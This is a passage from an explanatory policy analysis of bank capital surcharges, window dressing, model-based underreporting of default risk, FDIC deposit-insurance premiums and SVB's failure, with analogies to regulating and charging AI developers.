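Regulators use "window dressing" to mean a temporary cut around a reporting date. Derivatives are the clearest case. The score counts their notional amount, the face value used to calculate payments. A bank can reduce that total by delaying new contracts or cancelling pairs that offset each other, with little effect on its real risk.

European researchers looked for gaming by estimating banks' scores at other times of year. ECB (2018), a study by European Central Bank staff, recalculated scores every quarter for banks that together held about two-thirds of the euro area's banking assets. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, in a study that the Bank for International Settlements first published in 2021, did something similar for EU banks from 2014 to 2020. Scores were materially lower at year-end than in the quarters on either side. As a result, up to 13 banks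 faced lower capital requirements, and three of them avoided the G-SIB label.

The surcharge isn't necessarily the cause of a dip in December. Clients may trade less over the holidays. Annual accounts, some bank levies and contributions to the EU's fund for resolving failed banks also depend on year-end figures, so a bank has other reasons to appear small that day.

In the Basel Committee working paper *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) tried to isolate the surcharge's effect using confidential quarterly data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. These banks held 97 percent of the world's over-the-counter derivatives, which firms arrange privately instead of on an exchange. The researchers compared each bank's derivatives at year-end with those one quarter earlier and one quarter later. They split the banks into 15 that usually scored within 40 points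 below a step and 55 that scored above one or far from one. Other year-end rules apply to both groups, but only the 15 could easily save capital by cutting their scores a little.

Before the surcharge began to take effect in 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5 percent at year-end. Afterwards the group of 55 kept making cuts of about that size, while the group of 15 cut by more than 20 percent in 2019 and nearly 15 percent in 2020 and 2021. After allowing for size, type of business, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues attribute an extra 8 percentage points of the year-end cut to the surcharge. The 15 banks held €351 trillion of derivatives, so that is roughly €30 trillion a year, or about 5 percent of the world market and half of the total year-end contraction. Derivatives make up less than 7 percent of the Basel score, so these large cuts lowered the banks' scores only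 modestly.

Another cause could explain this result only if it started at about the same time as the surcharge and mainly affected banks just under a step. Such a cause is hard to imagine, though 15 banks is a small group. Most of them are G-SIBs and most of the 55 aren't, so the two groups differ in other ways too. But the estimate rose to 11 points when Naylor and colleagues kept only banks with more than €800 billion of assets, where the groups are more alike. The year-by-year gap is statistically clear only from 2017 to 2019.

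As printed, the paper's formula also roughly doubles the dip. It adds the gap to the earlier quarter and the gap to the later one, then divides by the average of those two quarters. A bank whose derivatives went from 100 to 90 and back to 100 would have a dip of 20 percent, although they fell by only 10 percent. If the paper calculated the dip this way, the €30 trillion should be about €15 trillion. The formula may only be a misprint, because the paper elsewhere treats a result of −100 percent as a doubling, which fits an ordinary percentage.

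Results for repos, short-term loans secured by securities, are weaker. The estimate is 13 points and barely statistically significant at the 10 percent level. Banks can let repos run off within days, so quarterly figures may miss much of the change. Bassi and co-authors (2023), whom Naylor and colleagues discuss, used daily transactions. They found that in the last four days of the year, G-SIBs near a step cut only the repos that would appear on their balance sheets, while G-SIBs further from a step made no cuts. The sample had only three banks of each type.

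Banks just above a step window-dress their figures less than banks just below one. Naylor and colleagues suggest that supervisors' discretion may explain this. Supervisors can move a bank into a higher band than its score implies, so a bank that lowered its score to just below a step might gain nothing. Letting officials override the score may therefore deter some gaming that the formula would reward.

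Under the Basel score, window dressing also affects banks that don't do it. If the world total of derivatives falls by 5 percent at year-end, a bank that keeps its derivatives unchanged gets about 5 percent more points for them. Banks that mainly take deposits and make loans can't shrink as quickly as banks that mainly trade, so they may look more systemically important than they are. The US score's fixed coefficients prevent this effect, though they don't stop a US bank from window dressing its own figures.

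### What averaging would change

The hypothetical bank in the surcharge example holds 8 percent of the world's derivatives, which contribute about 107 points to its US score. Cutting those holdings by 20 percent on 31 December removes 21 points. If the bank's score would otherwise be 845, the cut lowers it to 824, below the step at 830, and lowers its capital requirement by $7.5 billion. The bank can rebuild its holdings in January.

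The table shows how many points the same cut would remove under different reporting rules, assuming 250 trading days a year.

| What the bank reports | Cut lasts the final ten trading days of the year | Cut lasts two days at every month-end |
|---|---|---|
| Figure for 31 December | 21 points | 21 points |
| Average of 12 month-end figures | 2 points | 21 points |
| Average of daily figures | 1 point | 2 points |

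Using month-end averages would stop a bank from lowering its score by cutting back only in December, but the bank could still cut back at the end of every month. Fewer banks would probably do that, because they would lose more business and annoy their clients more. With daily averages, a bank would gain almost nothing from brief cuts.

Some real-world evidence comes from the leverage ratio, which EU banks could calculate from quarter-end positions while banks in some other places had to average daily positions. Aldasoro and co-authors (2022), in another study that Naylor and colleagues review, found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than the others. In 2019 the Basel Committee responded to this behavior by asking banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions.

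The Committee then turned to the surcharge, and in a 2024 consultation it saw benefits in making daily averaging the default, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB "Window Dressing"*. The Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposal uses daily averages for four of its nine newly averaged indicators, including derivatives, and monthly averages where daily figures would be costly or add little. Daily figures for cross-border claims would be costly because staff sometimes have to trace guarantors and collateral by hand. They would add little for assets that nobody trades, because a bank can't sell those quickly.

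In SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, a 2026 comment letter, securities industry trade associations argue that derivatives should be averaged no more often than monthly. More frequent reporting does cost money, but the Federal Reserve points out that G-SIBs already keep or report daily derivatives figures for other purposes. Judging by the table, the industry's preference would also leave banks room to cut their derivatives at month-end, and derivatives are the indicator with the best-documented problem.

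Other large banks would average four quarterly figures, because the Federal Reserve thinks they have less reason to manage the numbers. But a bank just under the line for G-SIB status might have good reason to, since crossing it brings a surcharge of at least 1 percent. This is probably harmless in the United States for now, since even the highest-scoring non-G-SIB bank was far below the line in 2015.

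The proposal's narrower steps would replace a large saving for banks close to a line with a small one for every bank. Under today's 100-point bands, a 21-point cut saves the hypothetical bank $7.5 billion if it crosses a step and nothing if it doesn't. A bank at a random place in a band would cross a step about 21 percent of the time, so the cut is worth $1.6 billion on average. Under 20-point bands, with each step worth $1.5 billion, the cut would always save at least $1.5 billion, and the average would still be $1.6 billion. Some banks might decide that the small saving isn't worth the trouble, but others that now have no reason to dress their figures would gain one, so the smaller steps need to be combined with averaging.

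### Reporting a lower estimate

Averaging helps only if the underlying figure is right. An auditor can check a bank's derivatives total by counting its contracts, but some capital rules rely on the bank's own estimate of its risk. Basel II, the 2007 version of the international rules, let banks use their own risk models to set the capital for each loan. One of the main inputs is the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a lower estimate means less capital.

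Two banks that lend to the same company should report roughly the same probability of default, because it describes the company and not the loan. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this to check German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Their test relied on the 45 banks, out of 1,603 in their data, that adopted internal models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over several years, so a company could have a loan from one bank whose estimate already set its capital requirement and a loan from another that still faced a flat capital charge on that portfolio. Both banks had to report an estimate, but only the first could reduce its capital requirement by reporting a low one.

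Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimates counted towards capital requirements. For a typical borrower, with about a 0.4 percent chance of default, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. If banks had used the default rates that actually followed, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent. The data cover the years after the financial crisis, so an unexpectedly bad economy could explain part of that gap, but it can't easily explain why two banks disagreed about the same company in the same year.

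Banks charged higher interest on the loans covered by their models than on other loans, although their reported estimates made the modeled loans look safer. This suggests they knew the modeled loans were riskier than they reported. Banks with more to gain from low estimates, such as those short of capital or those for which lending was a large part of the business, also reported lower default probabilities. The shortfall was greatest for the safest companies, where a small reduction in the estimate greatly reduces the capital the rules require.

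It is less clear how the underreporting happened. When an existing loan moved to the model-based approach, the bank's estimate for it didn't change noticeably, so banks don't seem to have lowered their old estimates. The underreporting was in new loans. Compared with estimates for loans made in the year before the reform, estimates for loans made in the year after fell further below actual default rates, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loan officers may have had less reason to record bad news that no formula could check. Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud, and compare the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops working well once people are rewarded for hitting it.

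Supervisors had approved all of these models, usually after waiting for years of data. Banks had to show that they had used a model internally for at least three years, and then had to validate it annually. The problem was worse under the more advanced rules, which let banks estimate their likely losses as well as the chance of default. It was milder for the few companies that had a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare that rating with the bank's estimate.

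Underreporting also shifted lending toward the largest banks. Only they could afford the models, and they increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that stayed on the flat charge. A rule meant to match capital to risk therefore helped expand the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

Behn and colleagues cite several studies that confirm their findings in other settings. Plosser and Santos (2014) compared American banks' estimates for the same large shared loans, and Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) examined banks' forecasts of their trading losses. Both found that banks with less capital tended to report less risk.

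### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee's main response was the output floor, which it agreed in December 2017. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with the standard formulas, and its total may not fall below 72.5 percent of the standard result. American banks already face a stricter limit because the Dodd-Frank Act makes the generally applicable standard calculation a minimum. According to *Capital Recalibration*, a summary by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the 2026 US proposal would replace the advanced approaches, which use banks' own credit models, with a revised framework for the largest banks.

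The table shows three hypothetical banks that each have $100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard formulas.

| Bank | Honest model result | Reported result | Result after the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and honest | $60 billion | $60 billion | $72.5 billion |
| Riskier, underreports by 15 percent | $90 billion | $76.5 billion | $76.5 billion |
| Riskier, underreports by a third | $90 billion | $60 billion | $72.5 billion |

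The floor limits the most aggressive bank, though that bank still reports $17.5 billion less than it should. The floor doesn't affect the bank that underreports by 15 percent, which is about how much German banks lowered their capital. It also penalizes the honest bank for underreporting it didn't do.

Critics object that a floor makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk. If the standard formula gives the same weight to all of the loans involved, the safe bank could replace safe loans with riskier ones that pay more interest, raising its honest result from $60 billion to $72.5 billion, and its capital requirement wouldn't change. That gives the bank a reason to make the switch. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, drew the same complaint, and regulators introduced internal models largely to answer it.

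The objection is right about the safe bank, but it assumes that banks would otherwise use their models to measure risk honestly. Where banks can understate risk for years without being caught, a limit on the total discount may be worth some lost precision. More precision is lost if the standard formula is crude, because the floor then binds on many safe banks. With a good formula, internal models have less to add. Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules with less discretion for banks, though they don't calculate whether the gains would exceed the costs.

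### Which inputs are easiest to change?

The evidence supports a rough ranking of inputs by how easily a bank can change them without changing its risk, from easiest to hardest. The order of the middle rows is debatable.

| Input | How a bank could lower it and stay as risky |
|---|---|
| The bank's own estimate of its risk | Choose a favourable model or leave out bad news, at no cost in lost business |
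| Easily traded positions on one date, such as derivatives and repos | Cut back for a few days |
| Easily traded positions averaged over month-ends | Cut back for a few days, twelve times a year |
| Hard-to-sell positions on one date, such as assets that rarely trade | Sell them, probably at a loss, and buy them back |
| Daily averages and totals for the whole year, such as short-term funding and payments | Move the business into a form that the score doesn't count |
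| Outsiders' judgments, such as examiners' ratings | Persuade the outsider |

The ranking does not show how well each input measures risk. Probability of default would be the most useful number in the table if firms reported it honestly, but it is also the easiest for them to manipulate. A regulator who used only figures that are hard to change would avoid most gaming but might charge firms mainly for their size.

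Changing how an input is measured can also make it harder to manipulate. Daily averaging moves derivatives from the second row to the fifth, mostly with data that banks already collect. The best check on a bank's own estimate is another bank's estimate for the same borrower, which a supervisor can get because companies often borrow from several banks. Frontier developers would be harder to check this way, since each knows far more about its own models than its rivals do.

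## Do risk-based charges rise at the worst time?

Most measures of risk look worst after the damage has started, so a charge based on them can be procyclical, rising in bad times and falling in good ones. Such a charge takes the most money from firms when they have the least to spare. A bank that pays a higher premium in a recession has less to lend, and weaker lending deepens the recession. Premiums for the Deposit Insurance Fund went through one full cycle of this kind between 1996 and 2011.

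### Free insurance, then an emergency

Most banks paid no premiums from 1996 to 2006 because the deposit insurance fund had met its target of 1.25 percent of insured deposits. That target was not based on an estimate of what the next crisis would cost. Banks that opened during those years joined the fund without paying into it, and fast-growing banks lowered the reserve ratio for everyone by adding insured deposits for free.

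At the end of 2007 the deposit insurance fund held about $52 billion, or 1.22 percent of insured deposits. Reaching 2 percent, the FDIC's later target, would have required about $86 billion. Collecting the missing $34 billion over the ten premium-free years would have cost the industry about $3.4 billion a year, and less once the fund earned interest. US banks made roughly $145 billion in profit in 2006.

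Premiums resumed in 2007, but the law that brought them back also gave older banks $4.7 billion of credits for their past contributions, and many banks used these up before paying cash. By then the crisis was close, and 25 banks failed in 2008 and 140 in 2009.

The FDIC responded with three charges in one year. At the start of 2009 it raised every bank's rate by 7 basis points, which took the soundest banks from 5–7 basis points to 12–14. In September it collected a special charge of 5 basis points on each bank's assets minus its core capital, which brought in about $5.5 billion. On 30 December it collected about $45 billion more by having banks prepay their premiums through the end of 2012. By then the fund's balance was nearly $21 billion below zero, because the FDIC had set aside money for failures it expected.

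The prepayment did less harm than its size suggests. It took banks' cash but did not immediately reduce their profits or capital, because they recorded it as an asset and expensed it each quarter as the premiums fell due. For the same reason, it did not initially raise the fund's balance, which stayed negative until 2011. The special charge, in contrast, directly reduced banks' 2009 earnings.

### Two reasons a premium rises in a slump

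A bank's own score worsens in a downturn as loans go bad, earnings fall and examiners lower its grades. Separately, failures drain the fund, and the insurer raises the whole rate schedule to refill it. The table shows both effects for the two hypothetical banks from the discussion of FDIC pricing, each with an assessment base of $100 billion. Examiners mark each bank one grade worse, and the FDIC then adds 7 basis points for everyone, as it did in early 2009. (The assessment base was narrower then, so 7 points raises more money today.)

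| Bank | Normal annual premium | After the downgrade | After the schedule also rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong financial ratios | $56 million | $69 million | $139 million |
| Weak financial ratios | $126 million | $166 million | $236 million |

For the strong bank, $70 million of the $83 million increase is unrelated to anything it did. When a bank's own score rises, the bank has probably become more likely to fail, and it can lower its charge by becoming safer. The increase in the schedule gives banks no reason to change, because every bank pays it whatever it does.

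With its 2011 scorecards, the FDIC tried to make a bank's score rise when the bank takes a risk, before the loans go bad. It also decided to hold a much larger insurance fund to keep the rate schedule steady.

### Steady rates and the 2 percent target

In December 2010 the FDIC adopted a long-term plan to charge moderate, steady rates through good and bad years. FDIC (2022) staff describe a sufficiently large fund as "a necessary precondition" for this. The FDIC estimated how large the fund needed to be by simulating how it would have performed in past years.

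In *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026*, a memo to the FDIC's board from its director of insurance and research, Felton (2025) describes how staff used the fund's losses and income from 1950 to 2010, a period with two banking crises. They calculated how high the reserve ratio would have had to be before each crisis for the fund to stay above zero with no increase in rates. It would have had to be more than 2.25 percent before the crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s and about 2 percent before the one that began in 2008. As a rough check on the second figure, the ratio fell 1.6 points, from 1.22 percent at the end of 2007 to −0.39 percent at the end of 2009, even with the emergency charges, so a fund that started at 2 percent would have stayed slightly above zero.

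The board has set the target at 2 percent every year since. Felton calls this the lowest level that would have kept the fund positive since 1950 without raising rates in a crisis, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.25 percent his staff found for the first crisis. His answer seems to be that 2 percent is a minimum and that the fund should be allowed to grow past it. The law now permits this, since it sets a floor of 1.35 percent and no ceiling. Rates step down when the ratio passes 2 percent and again at 2.5 percent, but they don't fall to zero as they did in 1996.

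The fund has never reached the 2 percent target. In June 2025 it held $145.3 billion, or 1.36 percent of insured deposits, and 2 percent would have been about $214 billion.

Mitchell and Kleinpaste (2026) challenge the simulation itself in *Is the FDIC's 2% Designated Reserve Ratio still the right target?* They point out that it counted losses as the FDIC estimated them during the crisis, a total of $102.6 billion from early 2008 to early 2010. Banks that failed between 2008 and 2013 eventually cost the fund about $69 billion, and the FDIC reversed earlier estimates in most of the following years. Mitchell and Kleinpaste also question how much weight to give losses from the 1980s, now that banks hold more capital and more assets they can sell easily. Both work for the American Bankers Association, whose members pay the premiums, though Mitchell used to hold Felton's job at the FDIC.

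Mitchell and Kleinpaste are probably right that the target would come down if the simulation used final losses. But the fund's balance falls when the FDIC records an expected loss, and a negative balance led to the emergency charges of 2009. Nobody knew then that a third of the estimated losses would not materialize, and losses might have been larger without the government's rescues, as Mitchell and Kleinpaste partly concede. A fund sized for final losses would keep rates steady only if its managers were willing to leave it below zero for a few years and borrow any cash they needed. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury, but Felton says it reserves this for unforeseen losses. Mitchell and Kleinpaste ask the FDIC to rerun the simulation and publish the result, but they don't propose a target themselves.

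### The plan under strain, 2020 to 2026

The plan's first test came in the second quarter of 2020, when the reserve ratio fell below 1.35 percent even though there was no wave of bank failures. Insured deposits had grown faster than the fund during the pandemic. The law gave the FDIC eight years to restore the ratio. The FDIC waited until it was clear the deposits would stay, then raised rates by 2 basis points from January 2023. The timing was fairly good because banks were profitable, but the fund had little time to grow before Silicon Valley Bank failed ten weeks later.

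Five banks failed in 2023, costing the fund $18.8 billion, excluding the part that banks repaid through a special charge. Failures from 2016 to 2022 had cost about $172 million a year. The reserve ratio fell to 1.11 percent, but the FDIC kept its regular rate schedule unchanged, which is how the 2010 plan was meant to work.

The special charge arose because the government protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those above the insurance limit. The law requires the FDIC to recover the cost of such protection from the industry. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, reports that the FDIC adopted the charge on 16 November 2023 and based it on uninsured deposits to target the kinds of banks that had benefited most. Most community banks paid nothing. The FDIC used deposits from the end of 2022, so no bank could reduce its charge by moving them.

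Banks paid in eight quarterly instalments, from June 2024 to March 2026. The rate was 3.36 basis points a quarter until the FDIC (2025) cut the last instalment to 2.97 to avoid collecting too much. A bank with $100 billion of deposits subject to the charge paid about $265 million over the two years. Payments began more than a year after the panic, and the banks knew the rate months beforehand, whereas the 2009 special charge came due in the middle of the crisis.

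By the first quarter of 2026 the ratio had recovered to 1.43 percent, and in June the FDIC proposed the rate cuts described earlier, worth about $4 billion a year. According to Bloomberg's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026), the agency's chairman, Travis Hill, argued that premiums divert money from lending to financing the federal government. ICBA (2026), the community banks' trade group, has long asked for lower rates once the fund reaches its legal minimum, so that small banks don't pay for the risks of the largest ones. Summers, at the Kansas City Fed, estimates that established community banks pay $1.6 billion a year now and would pay $1.1 billion under the proposal. The cuts can also be defended as fair, because the FDIC raised rates in 2023 to get the ratio back to 1.35 percent, and the ratio has since passed that level.

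The main argument against the cut is the FDIC's own. Seven months earlier, its staff wrote that the fund should keep growing so that banks wouldn't face higher rates in a downturn, when they can least afford them. Hill says that the 2 percent target stays and that the cut will slow progress towards it. At current rates, the FDIC expected to reach the target by the end of 2031. The $4 billion cut is a little under 0.04 percent of insured deposits, and the fund's ratio to those deposits would otherwise rise by about 0.1 percentage points a year, so the delay could be three or four years. If losses on the scale of 2008 came before the fund reached its target, a fund starting at today's level would fall below zero again.

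The fund has kept growing in the meantime, to 1.48 percent in the second quarter, according to an FDIC release reposted by Compliance Alliance. Other signs are mixed. EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion* (2026) reports that only 39 banks were on the FDIC's problem list in the third quarter, but unrealized losses on banks' securities grew from $327 billion to $486 billion in three months as interest rates rose.

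The proposal is much milder than the premium holiday of 1996, since the safest community banks would still pay 3 basis points. But it cuts rates in a good year while keeping a target that the fund is well short of. The cut would be easier to defend if a new simulation supported a lower target.

### What would a boom be for AI?

Banks share a cycle because they all lend into the same economy. AI developers have a funding cycle too, but the danger they pose depends more on what their models can do, so it could easily rise while funding falls. If investors lost interest in the same year that a new training method made models far more capable, a charge tied to developers' finances would fall as the risk rose.

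Bank regulators already have a tool that follows a build-up of risk instead of the damage. The countercyclical capital buffer, part of the Basel III rules, lets a regulator require banks to hold extra capital while credit is growing unusually fast and release them from it when trouble comes. The usual guide is the credit-to-GDP gap. It takes total private borrowing as a percentage of the economy's annual output and subtracts that ratio's long-run trend. Below a gap of 2 percentage points the guide suggests no buffer, and above 10 points it suggests 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. In between it rises in a straight line:

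buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

When the credit-to-GDP gap is 6 points, the Basel guide sets the countercyclical capital buffer at 1.25 percent of risk-weighted assets, or $12.5 billion for a bank with $1 trillion of them. Under this system of "guided discretion", regulators don't have to follow the guide, but they have to explain their decisions. In March 2020, the Bank of England cut the UK buffer from 1 percent to zero so that banks could keep lending.

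Mehta proposes an AI version based on a Capability Surge Index, the recent growth rate of Effective Compute-at-Risk summed across the developers that regulators have designated as systemically important. Two faster signals would supplement it: whether models have crossed preset thresholds on tests for dangerous capabilities, and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. When the index rose, a government coordinator would decide publicly whether to tighten requirements for all the designated developers. The coordinator could relax them when progress slowed. The requirements are operational, such as isolating a model from networks, limiting the tools it can use, slowing its deployment or ordering an independent audit. Mehta does not propose a fee, but a regulator could use the same index to raise one.

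Mehta acknowledges that the index can't distinguish a real acceleration from a race between companies or from ideas spreading among them. He replies that the credit-to-GDP gap can't distinguish a dangerous lending boom from healthy growth in finance either, and that the index is useful if it makes officials explain their reasoning against a common number. He also worries that developers who expect tighter rules after a milestone will hurry to reach it first, or hide that they have reached it. He proposes gradual increases, audits and penalties for misreporting. He accepts that his measures are estimates built on other estimates and could give false assurance.

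Like the Basel score for banks, Effective Compute-at-Risk can also miss a danger that grows everywhere at once, because Mehta scales a model's autonomy and reach from 0 to 1 against the most autonomous and most widely used models of the day. Suppose two developers' models each used 100 units of compute. The leader scores 1 for both autonomy and reach, and the other scores 0.5 for both, so the total is 100 + 25, or 125. If both models became twice as autonomous and reached twice as many users on the same compute, the total would still be 125. The tests would have to detect such a rise, or the regulator could fix the scale to a past year, as the Federal Reserve fixed its world totals.

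Relaxing the rules when progress slows is also harder to justify for AI than for banks. Credit booms end when borrowers repay or default, and either way the excess debt goes away. A model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become less capable because next year's model is only slightly better. Mehta argues that rules that visibly loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government, which may well be true. But it would be safer to loosen only the extra requirement for fast growth and keep the requirements based on models' current abilities.

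Speed is a bigger problem for fees than for operational controls, which can take effect the same day. Mehta notes that credit cycles take years while AI capability changes over weeks to quarters, and he would measure growth over similarly short periods. A surge fee billed months in arrears, as FDIC premiums are, could arrive after the developer had trained and released the model that triggered it. A fee would therefore work better as a price list published before anyone starts a training run.

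### Charging more after an incident

A large AI incident would raise charges in the same two ways as a bank failure. The responsible developer's score would worsen, and the fund would need refilling.

A higher charge after an accident would come at the worst time for the responsible developer, which would also be facing lawsuits, lost customers and nervous investors. Its rivals might gain customers if the accident looked like one company's carelessness, and they could then afford a higher charge. But if the accident made people doubt the technology itself, or led a government to suspend sales of similar models, all the developers paying the charge would be short of money at once, much as banks were in 2009.

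The public would probably want the charge to rise during a crisis. Congress toughened premium rules in 1991 and 2010, both times amid a wave of bank failures, but let most banks pay nothing in the calm decade between. The same pressure to cut charges in calm years would be more dangerous for an AI fund, which could fill up over several quiet years while models became steadily more capable. A lack of accidents in those years would be weak evidence that newer models were safe.

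The burden of refilling the fund depends mainly on how fast developers have to do it. Suppose five equal developers each pay $400 million a year, and an accident costs their fund $10 billion. The table shows each developer's total annual bill if the fund collects the $10 billion on top of regular premiums, both when all five pay and when the responsible developer goes bankrupt and the other four pay its share.

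| Time allowed to refill the fund | Bill with five payers | Bill with four payers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $2.4 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2 years | $1.4 billion | $1.65 billion |
| 8 years, as US law allows the FDIC | $650 million | $713 million |

High premiums may do less harm here than in banking. When premiums strain banks' finances, businesses that did nothing wrong lose their loans. An AI developer under similar strain might train fewer models or release them more slowly. Many people would welcome that after an accident, and it fits Trout's argument for charges that restrain activity. But the developer decides what to cut, and it could well start with safety testing, which brings in no revenue and delays products. A regulator could reduce this risk by charging developers a higher rate if they cut testing.

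The FDIC's special charge after the 2023 bank failures suggests a way to satisfy the public without billing developers when they are weakest. The FDIC announced the charge within eight months of the failures, fixed its base at a date before them, and spread the payments over two years, starting after the announcement. An AI fund could write similar terms into its rules from the start. It would also need a line of credit, because victims can't wait eight years for developers to refill the fund, and Congress would have to approve that credit before an accident.

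## Did the scores identify the banks that failed?

A risk-based charge works only if its score ranks firms roughly by risk. Bank regulators can test this by comparing old scores with later failures. The FDIC's scores have ranked banks well once trouble was visible but less well in calm years, and they barely measured the risks that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail in 2023.

### Right order, wrong prices

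The FDIC first tested its 1993 risk categories on banks from 1985 to 2000. It sorted banks from before 1993 as if the rules had already applied. Garnett and colleagues report that 0.77 percent of banks in the best category failed within five years, compared with 28.84 percent in the worst. The worst category's failure rate was 37 times as high as the best category's, but its original premium was only about a third higher.

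In 2007 the FDIC merged its nine categories into four. It later counted how many of the banks in each category from 2007 to 2012 failed within five years, splitting the best category into quarters because most banks were in it. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the annual rate that would have covered the losses, assuming that each failure costs the fund 20 percent of the bank's deposits and that failures are spread evenly over the five years.

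| Category | Failed within five years | Annual rate in 2007–08 | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, safest quarter | 0.51% | 5–7 bp | 2 bp |
| I, second quarter | 0.83% | 5–7 bp | 3 bp |
| I, third quarter | 1.99% | 5–7 bp | 8 bp |
| I, riskiest quarter | 4.57% | 5–7 bp | 18 bp |
| II | 4.82% | 10 bp | 19 bp |
| III | 13.09% | 28 bp | 52 bp |
| IV | 60.60% | 43 bp | 242 bp |

The categories put the banks in the right order, but the worst banks paid less than a fifth of their break-even rate. As in 1993, the FDIC kept the top rates low to protect weak banks. These were also crisis years, so the break-even rates would be lower over a full cycle.

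The 60 percent figure overstates how well the system identified failing banks early. The FDIC counted each bank once for every quarter, so a bank that slid from category I to category IV before failing appears in both rows. Some of the banks in category IV were already close to failure when examiners put them there. Category I also produced many failures because it was so large. At these rates, 900 banks in category I would produce about 18 failures, the same number as 30 banks in category IV.

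### How early could the formula tell?

When the FDIC introduced its current formula for small banks in 2016, it compared the new formula with the old one using an accuracy ratio. A ratio of 1 means that every bank that failed within three years had a worse score than every bank that survived, and 0 means the formula did no better than chance. The table also shows, in brackets, the chance that the formula gave a randomly chosen failed bank a worse score than a randomly chosen survivor, which is (1 + accuracy ratio) ÷ 2.

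| Scores at the end of | Old formula | 2016 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.35 (67%) | 0.70 (85%) |
| 2007 | 0.56 (78%) | 0.78 (89%) |
| 2008 | 0.78 (89%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| 2009 | 0.90 (95%) | 0.94 (97%) |
| 2010 | 0.94 (97%) | 0.97 (98%) |
| 2011 | 0.93 (97%) | 0.95 (98%) |

The comparison makes the new formula look better than it is, because the FDIC fitted it to bank data through 2011 and failures through 2014, including the failures it was then tested on. The FDIC had fitted the old formula to data from 1984 to 2005, so its 2006 result is much closer to a real forecast. Because very few banks failed in the years before 2006, the FDIC had also trained the old formula to predict whether examiners would downgrade a bank within a year, rather than whether it would fail, which put it at a further disadvantage. In the next crisis, the current formula will probably score between 0.35 and 0.70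 at the same early stage.

Both formulas were very accurate from 2009, but by then the banks had already made the bad loans. In 2006, when a higher premium might still have discouraged some of those loans, the old formula got a third of the pairs wrong.

### Testing the large-bank scorecard

For large banks, which seldom fail, the FDIC instead tested how well each set of measures matched its analysts' ranking from the end of 2009. The table gives the percentage of the variation in that ranking that each set accounts for.

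| Measures from | CAMELS ratings alone | Ratings and ratios then in use | 2011 scorecard measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10% | 19% | 46% |
| 2006 | 13% | 21% | 47% |
| 2007 | 19% | 32% | 56% |
| 2008 | 40% | 48% | 67% |

Examiners' ratings from 2006 did little to predict a large bank's condition three years later. The new measures did much better, but the test was easier than a real forecast. The FDIC chose the measures because they fitted this ranking. According to its 2010 proposal, it also estimated a separate model for each year, whereas the real scorecard uses a single set of weights based largely on the four-year average. The ranking was a matter of judgment, so as a check the staff replaced it with a record of whether each bank had failed or needed significant government support by the end of 2009, and found that mostly the same measures still mattered.

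### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, had about $209 billion of assets when it failed on 10 March 2023. At the end of 2022, its parent group's highest-quality capital was 12 percent of risk-weighted assets, compared with an average of 10 percent at other large banks, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The Congressional Research Service (2023) also found that SVB did not stand out for low capital.

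Examiners gave SVB a 2 ("satisfactory") for management every year from 2017 to 2021 and a 1 ("strong") for liquidity in May 2021. They knew about many of its weaknesses. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, they told the bank in a March 2019 letter that it still needed "significant efforts" to bring its risk management up to standard, but they kept the management rating at 2. The Federal Reserve issued 54 formal findings to the group from 2019 onward, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022, about triple the number at similar firms.

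Federal Reserve OIG (2023), a report by the central bank's inspector general, found that supervisors did not lower SVB's overall rating until August 2022. The Federal Reserve's review attributes the delay to supervisors' slowness in reaching consensus and gathering more evidence. As the bank grew, a new team took over in 2021 and inherited a satisfactory rating. In November 2021 the team found basic flaws in how SVB managed liquidity, but wondered whether it was reasonable to change a rating that was only a few months old.

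SVB's premium is not public because the FDIC restricts disclosure of banks' risk classifications, but the pricing formula gives a rough estimate of how much the downgrades raised it. Suppose that SVB had a 1 for liquidity and a 2 for everything else, and that in August 2022 its management grade went to 3 and its liquidity grade to 2. Its weighted rating would rise from 1.9 to 2.25, adding 2.9 points to its total score if its loss severity factor was 1. For a bank with a score of 40, that adds about half a basis point to the premium, or $10 million a year on an assessment base of $200 billion. Examiners also planned to lower SVB's grade for sensitivity to market risk from 2 to 3, which would have added another $4 million a year, but the bank failed first. These increases are small compared with the $1.8 billion loss on a single sale of securities that SVB announced two days before it closed.

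### What the inputs left out

SVB had 55 percent of its assets in securities, more than twice the average for large banks, and classified 78 percent of those as "held to maturity". That came to about $91 billion of securities, which a bank records at cost even when their market price falls. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in interest rates reduced their market value by roughly 6.2 percent, or about $5.6 billion, without changing SVB's reported capital.

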